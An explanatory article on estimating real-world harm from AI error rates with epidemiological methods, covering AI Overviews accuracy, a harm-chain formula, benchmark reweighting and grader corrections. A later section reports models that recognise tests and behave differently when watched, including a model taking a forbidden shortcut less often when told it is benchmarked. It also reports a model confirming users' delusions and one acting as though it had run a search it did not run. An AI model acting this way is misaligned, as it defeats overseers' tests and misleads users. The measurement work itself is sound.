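# Estimating real-world harm from AI error rates with the methods of epidemiology

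## The basic calculation and the terms it needs

Epidemiology is the study of how often illness and injury occur in populations and what makes them more or less common. Risk assessment, a related discipline first developed for chemicals and pollution, estimates how many people a hazard is likely to hurt, sometimes before anyone has been exposed to it. Some researchers now want to apply both to artificial intelligence. The usual measure of an AI system's reliability is the share of questions it gets wrong on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. To estimate the number of injuries from this benchmark error rate, an analyst must also know how many people use the system, what they ask, what they do with a wrong answer and what happens to them afterwards.

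### Nine per cent of five trillion

In April 2026, the New York Times published a much-quoted attempt at the first part of this calculation. It had commissioned Oumi, an AI start-up, to analyze Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model produced them, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong.

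Nine per cent of 5 trillion is 450 billion wrong answers a year. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 51 million an hour.

Other reports of the same study give different figures. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, exactly half as many, because Chandler explicitly assumes that only 50% of searches produce an overview. TechSpot gives more than 57 million an hour, which is the result one gets by rounding the error rate up to one in ten and applying it to every search. The phrase "tens of millions" covers all of these figures, since Chandler's is still about 26 million an hour.

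Chandler is right that a search without an overview cannot produce a wrong overview. It is harder to say whether half of searches have one, because the share depends on the date and on the searches sampled. Pew Research Center found an AI summary on 18% of the Google searches in its study in March 2025. *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the share was about 43% according to the web-traffic firm Similarweb and about 48% according to its competitor Semrush. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overviews on 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries in December 2025, but on only 8.1% of queries that were trending at the time. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries issued in March and April 2026,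 and on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

| Share of searches with an overview | Basis | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no adjustment | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues, real users' queries | 232 billion | 26 million |
| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 43% | Similarweb, July 2026 | 194 billion | 22 million |
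| 18% | Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 81 billion | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending queries | 62 billion | 7 million |

Every row uses 5 trillion searches and a 9% error rate. For early 2026, the rows with an adjustment near one half seem most reasonable, because trending queries are unrepresentative of searches in general and Pew's figure was a year old by then. The unadjusted figure of 51 million is therefore probably about double the true one.

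The number of searches is also uncertain. Weinstein, a Google executive, has publicly repeated the figure of over 5 trillion a year, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces it to internal company data from January 2025, thirteen months before Oumi's second round of tests. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) uses 16 billion searches a day, or nearly 6 trillion a year, which would raise every row by about a sixth.

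In *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) gives the company's own account, which bases the 91% accuracy figure on 1,609 questions, far fewer than 4,326. Oumi kept only the searches that returned an overview and for which Oumi could find every cited passage. Of the 1,609 overviews, 137 (8.5%) were wrong. Rounding that to 9% adds about 24 billion wrong answers a year to the unadjusted total.

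The press also seems to have used the wrong denominator, the total out of which failures are counted. Search Engine Land and others reported that the share of *correct* answers whose cited sources did not fully back them rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. Webb gives the same two percentages as shares of *all* 158 overviews that Oumi could compare across both rounds. As shares of only the correct overviews, they would be about 42% and 60%.

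### What Google disputed, and what nobody measured

Google rejected the analysis. A spokesperson told Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark "known for being full of errors", and did not reflect what people search for.

The complaint about grading has some merit. The grader, meaning the human or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, was OpenAI's GPT-5, which compared each overview with the benchmark's reference answer. Webb says that Oumi checked samples of the machine judgements by hand, but the only error figures in the account are for a different model, which judged sourcing. Webb responds to the complaint about mistakes in the benchmark by saying that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on SimpleQA and on a fact-checked subset that Google prefers. That gap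 is small compared with the 91% accuracy rate, but it is about a third of the 9% error rate, which is the figure that gets multiplied by trillions.

The complaint about unrealistic questions is the most serious of the three. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of two older OpenAI models got wrong, so it is harder than a random set of factual questions. A model's error rate on it may therefore differ from the error rate in use, which is the share of outputs received by real users that are wrong.

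A further gap has nothing to do with Google's objections. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that the study did not ask whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which contain plenty of mistakes of their own. Other research has come near this question without settling it:

- Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, looked at searches about pregnancy and baby care. Where an overview shared the page with a featured snippet (a passage that Google lifts from a website), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. A disagreement does not reveal which of them is wrong.
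- Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google and found that the pages cited by overviews scored worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. Xu and colleagues, with trending queries and a different yardstick, found the overviews' sources *more* credible than the rest of the first page. Both teams compared sources. Neither compared the accuracy of what a reader would come away believing.
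- Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment, the design best suited to such a comparison. PPC Land reports that among 1,065 users overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and did not improve the experience of searching. The outcomes were behaviour and satisfaction, though, and a satisfied searcher can still be misinformed.

Even with every input corrected, the result would be a count of wrong answers rather than injured people. One of the errors the Times highlighted was an overview that dated the opening of Bob Marley's house as a museum to 1987 instead of 1986, and it is hard to imagine that harming anyone. Wrong answers to health questions can be more dangerous. Agnoli and colleagues graded overviews against criteria written by physicians, and where those criteria anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful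 claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. That figure still describes only what the overviews said, and a claim can injure someone only after a person reads it, believes it and acts on it.

### The harm chain

The missing steps can go into a single formula:

H = N × q × e × a × h

H is the expected number of injuries in a year. N is the number of users, and q is the number of relevant questions each of them asks in that year. The error rate in use, e, is the share of those questions that get a wrong answer. The chance that a user acts on a wrong answer is a, and the chance that acting on it causes an injury is h. Acting includes doing nothing because of a wrong answer, such as staying at home on bad advice. The sequence of exposure, wrong output, action and injury is the harm chain.

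The units are a useful check. Multiplying users by questions per user per year, wrong answers per question, actions per wrong answer, and injuries per action gives injuries per year. The Times's calculation uses only the first three terms. In it, N × q is the number of searches that show an overview, and e is 9%.

As an invented example, suppose a health chatbot has 10 million users who each ask it two urgent questions a year, such as whether a chest pain needs an ambulance. Suppose also that 5% of the answers are wrong, users act on 20% of the wrong ones, and 1% of those actions lead to serious injury.

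| Step | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent questions | 10,000,000 × 2 | 20,000,000 |
| Wrong answers | × 5% | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers acted on | × 20% | 200,000 |
| Serious injuries | × 1% | 2,000 |

None of these values comes from data. They are round numbers that make the arithmetic visible.

The chance of serious injury per question is 5% × 20% × 1%, or one in 10,000. Over 20 million questions in a year, that comes to 2,000 injuries, which sounds less tolerable to most people than the risk per question. The same product also gives a million wrong answers that year, and a headline could use either total.

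Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. A developer who cannot get the error rate below 5% could, on paper, prevent as many injuries as halving it would by persuading half of the people who now act on wrong answers to ring a nurse first. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating exposure, which it defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur", so that analysts can tell whether a system has become more dangerous or is just being used more. Suppose the chatbot's error rate falls from 5% to 3% while its users double to 20 million. Injuries rise from 2,000 to 2,400, even though each answer is less likely to be wrong.

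An exposure figure is meaningful only if its unit (persons, conversations or messages) is stated. The million wrong answers reach fewer than a million people, because some users get more than one. If errors occur at random, the chance that a user with two questions gets at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so 975,000 people are affected. If instead every affected user gets two wrong answers, because the chatbot handles their language or their illness badly, only 500,000 people are affected.

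### Risk, rate and the rest of the vocabulary

Machine-learning researchers use "error rate" to mean a proportion, which is not measured per unit of time. Epidemiologists distinguish proportions from rates, at least in principle. In *Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Occurrence*, Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts (2013) define risk as the proportion of a population that develops a condition over a stated period, and a rate as new cases per unit of time at risk. In a standard textbook, Rothman (2002) writes that a risk can be interpreted in the same way as a probability. Epidemiologists' terms are not always consistent, though. CDC's *Lesson 3*, from a course by the US public health agency, gives "attack rate" as another name for a proportion.

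For the chatbot, 2,000 injuries among 10 million users is a risk of 2 in 10,000 over one year, if nobody is injured twice. If all the users stay for the full year, the rate is 2 per 10,000 person-years, a person-year being one person followed for one year. If the average user instead gives up after six months and there are still 2,000 injuries, the users contribute only 5 million person-years and the rate is 4 per 10,000 person-years. The risk is the same, but injuries happen twice as often for each year of use, which matters when comparing a service people use for a month with one they keep for years.

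Incidence is the number of new cases, and prevalence is the number of people living with a condition at a given moment. The harm chain gives incidence. If the 2,000 injuries occur evenly through the year and each takes three months to heal, about 500 people have one on any given day. If the injuries are permanent, the number of people living with one reaches 10,000 after five years, minus any deaths. A single-day survey could therefore find far fewer or far more injured people than the annual figure, even if both are correct.

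Epidemiologists compare people who use a product (the exposed) with people who do not (the unexposed) in two ways. Relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, and risk difference is the risk among the exposed minus the risk among the unexposed. Suppose that in a year 10 in every 10,000 non-users suffer a serious injury of the relevant kind, and 12 in every 10,000 chatbot users do. The relative risk is 1.2 and the risk difference is 2 in 10,000. If the injury were rarer, affecting 1 in 10,000 non-users and 3 in 10,000 users, the relative risk would be 3, which sounds far more alarming, but the risk difference would still be 2 in 10,000. In both cases, there would be 2,000 extra injuries among 10 million users, provided the two groups are otherwise alike. Relative risk is often more useful for judging whether an exposure causes harm at all, but estimating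 the number of people hurt requires the risk difference.

### The four steps of risk assessment

Chemical regulators have had a standard procedure for this kind of problem since 1983, when a US National Research Council report divided risk assessment into four steps. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still follows it, and the harm chain fits into it fairly well.

The first step, hazard identification, is to determine whether an exposure can cause a given harm at all. For the chatbot, this means identifying which wrong answers could injure someone, such as advice to sleep off the symptoms of a stroke, and excluding those that couldn't, such as a wrong date for a museum. These choices define what counts as "wrong" in e and "relevant" in q, so careless ones introduce errors into every later step.

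Dose-response assessment describes how the likelihood and severity of harm change with the amount and conditions of exposure. The harm chain reduces this to a × h, the 0.2% of wrong answers that end in injury. This is crude because it assumes a user's tenth piece of bad advice is as dangerous as the first. People might learn to distrust a chatbot that has misled them, or they might rely on it more the longer they use it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for studying AI as an influence on public health, says it is not yet known how the effects of AI on health vary with the dose, and that the pattern may be unlike any that epidemiologists have tools for.

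Exposure assessment measures how much contact people have with the hazard, how often and for how long. Here N and q correspond to the litres of water drunk in a study of lead pipes, and e corresponds to the concentration of lead. The EPA's definition also includes estimating future exposures to a chemical that nobody has released yet. A developer deciding whether to launch an AI system is in the same position.

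The last step, risk characterisation, combines the others into a judgement about the risk, with an account of the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. EPA's *Human Health Risk Assessment* treats the numerical estimate as only half of this step. The other half is a description of how gaps in the data and natural variation might affect that estimate. By that standard, "2,000 serious injuries a year" and "tens of millions of wrong answers an hour" are both unfinished risk characterisations.

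### What the multiplication takes for granted

The harm chain is mathematically sound as long as each term describes the cases left after the previous step. The 20% must be the chance that people act on these particular wrong answers, and the 1% must be the chance of injury among the wrong answers that people acted on. In practice, the inputs tend to come from separate studies of different groups, so the product can be badly wrong even if every average in it is correct.

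Suppose that 100,000 of the chatbot's million wrong answers are dangerous, with a 10% chance of injuring anyone who follows them, and that the other 900,000 are harmless. The average chance of injury is then 1% per wrong answer followed. If users act on 20% of wrong answers overall, multiplying the averages gives 2,000 injuries. But the true number depends on how often users follow the dangerous answers. With the same two averages, it is 500 if those answers look odd and users follow only 5% of them, and 5,000 if users are frightened and follow half of them.

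The 2,000 also depends on several other premises:

- The 5% holds for the urgent questions that users really type, in their own words, and the grader was right about which answers were wrong.
- Testing turned up enough failures to measure. If the truly dangerous answer occurs once in 100,000 questions, a benchmark of a few thousand will most likely contain no example of it.
- An average of two questions each is a fair description of 10 million people, some of whom will ask nothing and some of whom will ask forty.
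- Users act on wrong answers, and come to harm through them, about as often as the 20% and the 1% suggest, with no pharmacist or relative stepping in more often than those figures already allow.
- The injuries would not have happened anyway. The 2,000 is gross harm, every injury that passes through an error. Net harm subtracts what the same people would have suffered without the chatbot, and it can be negative.
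- Five single numbers can stand in for five ranges, some of them wide.

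## Why a benchmark error rate is not the error rate in use

Estimating harm with the harm chain requires a value for e, the error rate in use. Developers seldom know this rate before launch and outsiders seldom know it afterwards, so analysts tend to use a benchmark result instead, as the newspapers did with Google's 9%. Both rates are shares of outputs that are wrong or unsafe, but the benchmark error rate covers a fixed set of test items chosen by the benchmark's creators, while the error rate in use covers all outputs in response to whatever real users type in a stated setting and period.

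A benchmark error rate can estimate the error rate in use if the test items are a random sample of real questions and the model and grading standard are the same. Otherwise, an analyst can sort the items into types and weight the error rate for each type by its share of real questions.

### Reweighting to real use

The formula is a weighted average:

e = Σ sₖ × eₖ

Here sₖ is the share of real questions that belong to type k, and eₖ is the model's error rate on questions of that type. The shares come from usage data, and in practice the error rates have to come from the benchmark.

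Epidemiologists do much the same thing when they standardise death rates for age. A seaside town with many pensioners can have a higher death rate than a university town even if its residents are healthier at every age. To compare the towns fairly, they apply each town's death rate in each age group to the same standard population. For a chatbot, the question types correspond to the age groups, and real traffic corresponds to the standard population. Epidemiologists can choose a standard population by convention because they mostly want a fair comparison, but someone estimating injuries needs the actual mix of questions.

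Which of two models looks better can depend on the mix of question types. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benchmark for health chatbots has 100 questions of each of three types, but real users mostly want general information.

| Question type | Share of benchmark | Share of real use | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 33.3% | 80% | 5% | 2% |
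| Medicines | 33.3% | 15% | 6% | 8% |
| Emergencies | 33.3% | 5% | 7% | 14% |
| **Benchmark error rate** | | | **6%** | **8%** |
| **Reweighted to real use** | | | **5.25%** | **3.5%** |

Model A scores higher on the benchmark, but model B would give a third fewer wrong answers in use. However, B would make more errors in emergencies, which account for 500 of 10,000 real questions. B gets 70 of those 500 wrong, and A gets 35. If most injuries come from emergencies, A is probably safer despite its higher overall error rate in use. It is therefore better to run the harm chain separately for each type of question, with its own chances of action and injury, and then add up the injuries.

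### A correction for safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks that test whether models behave harmfully, and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of items a model passes or fails. Some benchmark authors call this proportion a probability of unsafe behaviour, although it describes only the prompts they happened to include. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms.

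Their proposed correction is a version of reweighting:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real traffic

They took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats. WildChat's creators collected the chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish them. The calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024, is as follows.

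| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence in WildChat | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text appears to swap the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content, and its figures do not multiply correctly.

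The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only four points apart, but the model would let through nearly ten times as many sexual requests, mostly because users make them 7.5 times as often. Yu and colleagues write that their correction preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one type of request, because the correction multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence, but not for the total. Averaged over the four types, Claude 3 Opus looks slightly safer than Llama 3 8B, having refused 85% of requests against Llama's 83%. Weighted by prevalence, Opus lets through about 2,000 requests per 100,000 and Llama about 1,370, because Opus refused only 69% of sexual requests, against Llama's 80%, and sexual requests far outnumber the other types.

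The models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers illustrate the method but are not a guide to any current system. The weights are also doubtful because public chat datasets skew toward casual use, according to Anthropic's description of a programme that opens its usage data to outside researchers. The formula counts every answer other than a refusal as a failure, though a model can discuss violence harmlessly. It also assumes that a violent message in WildChat is as likely to get a harmful answer as a prompt in AIR 2024 with the same label.

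### Errors that reweighting leaves in place

A little algebra separates what reweighting can repair from what it can't. Write b for the benchmark error rate, tₖ for a type's share of the benchmark, and bₖ for the error rate on the benchmark's items of that type. Then

e − b = Σ (sₖ − tₖ) × bₖ + Σ sₖ × (eₖ − bₖ)

The terms containing sₖ − tₖ come from testing the wrong mix of questions, and reweighting removes them. The terms containing eₖ − bₖ remain even with perfect weights, because they come from test items that are easier or harder than real questions of the same type.

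The most obvious reason the two rates differ is that test items are sometimes chosen to be hard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company picks test conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence that are likely to produce a bad response, and that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Choosing hard cases is useful because such conversations are rare, and because a test that every model passes cannot show whether the next one is better. But an 8% failure rate on OpenAI's psychosis and mania test does not mean that 8% of real users in that state get a bad answer.

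Even the improvement from one model to the next may not carry over from benchmarks to real use. On the same tests, failures fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, 61% for suicide and self-harm, and 94% for emotional dependence. OpenAI estimated that in real traffic they fell by 65%, 65% and about 80%.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, makes a much larger comparison. It compares how often several GPT-5 models failed on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, with how often the same models failed in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence, while the corresponding failure occurred in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in real use. Most of that gap exists because few real conversations involve violence.

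Combining the two papers gives a rough test of the prevalence correction. The table shows GPT-5.4's failure rate on challenging prompts multiplied by the WildChat prevalence that Yu and colleagues used, and compares the result with what happened in production (real use of the released product).

| Type | Failures on challenging prompts | Predicted per 100,000 | Observed per 100,000 | Prediction |
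|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 134 | 13.7 | 10 times too high |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 397 | 110.2 | 3.6 times too high |
| Hate | 5.7% | 8 | 39.0 | 5 times too low |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.7 | 3.7 | 6 times too low |

This comparison isn't entirely fair to the method, because the categories in the two sources don't match exactly and WildChat is several years older than GPT-5.4. Hard prompts would explain why two predictions are too high but not why two are too low. Outdated weights or mismatched labels seem likelier causes of the low ones. Reweighting still reduces the error for violence from a factor of about 1,200 to within a factor of ten, which is a big improvement, but the resulting figure is a poor basis for counting injuries.

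Multiplying a benchmark error rate of zero by any prevalence gives an estimate of zero, even when errors occur in use. GPT-5.4 and its three predecessors all failed on 0% of the challenging prompts about extremism, yet in production extremist content appeared in 0.1 to 4.6 of every 100,000 replies, depending on the model.

Conversation length also matters. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks (68%) test isolated single exchanges, but some of the worst failures develop only over dozens of exchanges. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of conversations in which Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of surveillance or conspiracy, typically over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, as the beliefs grew more elaborate. Weighting the results of one-message tests cannot reveal a failure that takes 40 messages to develop. For this reason,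 OpenAI has built a separate set of long, difficult conversations, and it estimates that its models stayed over 95% reliable on them.

A benchmark result also applies to only one version of a model. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Williams and colleagues measured hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.2's rate for the whole period would have underestimated the harm from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 by about half. Rates also changed while the model stayed the same, often by more than they changed between releases. Changes in what users asked could have caused this, as could OpenAI's updates to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

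Contamination usually lowers the benchmark error rate. Developers train models on internet text, which may include the test items and their answers. A model that has memorised an answer will get that item right but may get a similar question from a real user wrong. Yu and colleagues recommend checking for such leaks and designing tests that resist them. An analyst who has only the final score cannot correct for contamination, because the score does not show which items leaked.

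### Models that can tell a test from real use

Human subjects sometimes change their behaviour because researchers are watching, which epidemiologists call the Hawthorne effect. Language models pose a similar problem, known as evaluation awareness. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.3 70B with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones and correctly classified existing safety tests as tests.

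Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. Much of its ability to tell them apart seems to rest on crude cues such as exam-style questions. Models do not always say when they have noticed a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

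A model's ability to recognise a test biases the estimate only if the model then behaves differently. The evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when an added line stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

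Benchmarks can also overstate the error rate in use, because some models do worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance considerably, and a false description had the opposite effect from a true one. The gap between tests and real situations was widest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

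These findings can be reconciled, because peralice's added line also contained a hint about what the benchmark was measuring. But a benchmark error rate can be higher or lower than the error rate in use. An analyst estimating harm therefore cannot treat it as a lower bound, which Yu and colleagues suggest doing, or assume that multiplying it by a standard safety factor gives a cautious estimate.

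### Measuring on real traffic

The most direct remedy is to grade a random sample of what the model tells real users. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, did this for 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which includes leading users into false beliefs and taking over decisions that depend on the users' own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

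Severe "reality distortion potential" appeared in 0.076% of the sampled conversations, or about 1,140. This category covers conversations in which the model confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information, whether or not the user believes what it says. In 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. They looked for those signs in moderate cases too, so the ratio of the two percentages, 63%, is not the share of severe cases that affected the user's beliefs or actions. They regard 0.048% as probably a lower bound, since a user who is harmed may never return to the conversation to mention it.

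The weights matter because the rate varies widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A test built entirely from relationship questions would have given a rate of about 8%, a poor estimate of the rate across all conversations with Claude.

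Other kinds of error are much harder to measure in real traffic because nobody has written down the right answers, whereas a benchmark like SimpleQA has a reference answer for every question. A grader reading real conversations can spot flattery or a scripted love letter from the text alone, but may not notice a wrong drug dose. Users' ratings aren't a reliable substitute for reference answers. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more approval than average.

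The other drawback is that people have to encounter the errors before anyone can count them. Williams and colleagues try to avoid this with "deployment simulation". They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Graders count the failures, and the resulting rate serves as a forecast of the failure rate after release. Because the prompts are real, the model also has difficulty recognising the test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests.

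Williams and colleagues checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in a new release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall. The worst forecast was for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, some of which they say they have since fixed.

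The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT use. A hospital that gives its staff a chatbot through a business account could have a very different mix of questions, and would need its own sample.

Outside researchers can seldom do any of this because the conversations are private. When Williams and colleagues ran their simulation on the public WildChat dataset instead of recent ChatGPT conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75, which is surprisingly good for data from 2023 and 2024. But WildChat came from ChatGPT users, so it may be less useful for forecasting how other companies' products behave. Anthropic has let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude usage data, through a tool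 meant to protect users' privacy, and hopes to expand the programme.

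## Estimating failures that are rare

Some failures are very rare in real traffic. Williams and colleagues, for example, found extremist content in fewer than 5 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies. At such rates, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real failures, because nearly all the outputs it checks are acceptable. Tests before release may also be too small to contain a single failure.

### When most of the flags are false

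Epidemiologists describe a screening test by its sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. For a grader of AI outputs, sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it does not flag.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Ten million outputs contain 1,000 failures, and the grader flags 900 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 acceptable outputs, or 9,999. Of the 10,899 outputs it flags in total, only about one in twelve is a real failure. The flagged outputs make up about 0.11% of all outputs, which is about eleven times the true failure rate.

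Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. It starts from the two sources of flags, real failures and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0000899 / 0.899, which equals the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

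However, the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, the 0.109% of outputs flagged and the 0.1% expected from false alarms. An analyst who believes the specificity is 99.91%, when it is really 99.90%, will get 2.1 failures per 10,000, about double the true rate. One who believes it is 99.89% will get a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero. Errors in sensitivity matter much less, since assuming 90% when it is really 80% makes the corrected estimate only 11% too low.

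Published figures can be sensitive to errors this small. Sharma and colleagues gave a confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for signs of distorted beliefs among Claude users. Random sampling of 1.5 million conversations would alone produce an interval about this wide, so the interval probably leaves out grader error. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would shift the estimate by more than the interval's width.

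Measuring specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require hand-labelling about 384,000 acceptable outputs. Anyone who could label that many random outputs would not need the correction, because they could estimate the failure rate directly by counting the 38 or so failures they would find, with a margin of error less than a third as wide.

Checking the flagged outputs takes much less work. A random 1,000 of the 10,899 would contain about 83 real failures, which is enough to estimate the number of failures among all the flags to within about 20%. Dividing that estimate by the grader's sensitivity gives a failure rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 per 10,000 outputs. The main weakness of this method is the sensitivity figure, which is hard to check because the 100 missed failures are scattered among nearly 10 million unflagged outputs. Checking a few thousand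 of those would most likely turn up none. An analyst can test the grader on known failures instead, but these may be easier to spot than the ones it misses in use.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest uses to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. The system samples suspicious posts more often than others, then gives each of them less weight so that the estimate still represents all views. A language model labels the sample. When 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false, so the Pinterest team tunes the model's prompts mainly to avoid false positives. The team applies the Rogan-Gladen correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured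 prevalence, or when the model's bias grows large enough to look like a real trend.

### Corrections for model graders

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy as well as sampling error in the test set. They also compared using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate the grader with using them to judge outputs directly. By their formula, if the grader is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers, calibration gives the more precise estimate only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If the grader is right 99% of the time, the range widens to between about 1% and 99%, but most of the failures discussed here are still too rare to fall within it.

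Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The analyst starts with the share of all traffic that the machine flags. The analyst then takes a smaller sample graded by both humans and the machine, and adds the human failure rate minus the machine's. If the machine flags 0.109% of that sample and humans find failures in 0.010%, the analyst subtracts 0.099 percentage points from the machine's figure for all traffic.

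The choice between the methods depends partly on where the human labels came from. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average error is the same in the labelled sample as in the traffic. The Rogan-Gladen estimate assumes only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased when the sample and the traffic had different failure rates, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate did not.

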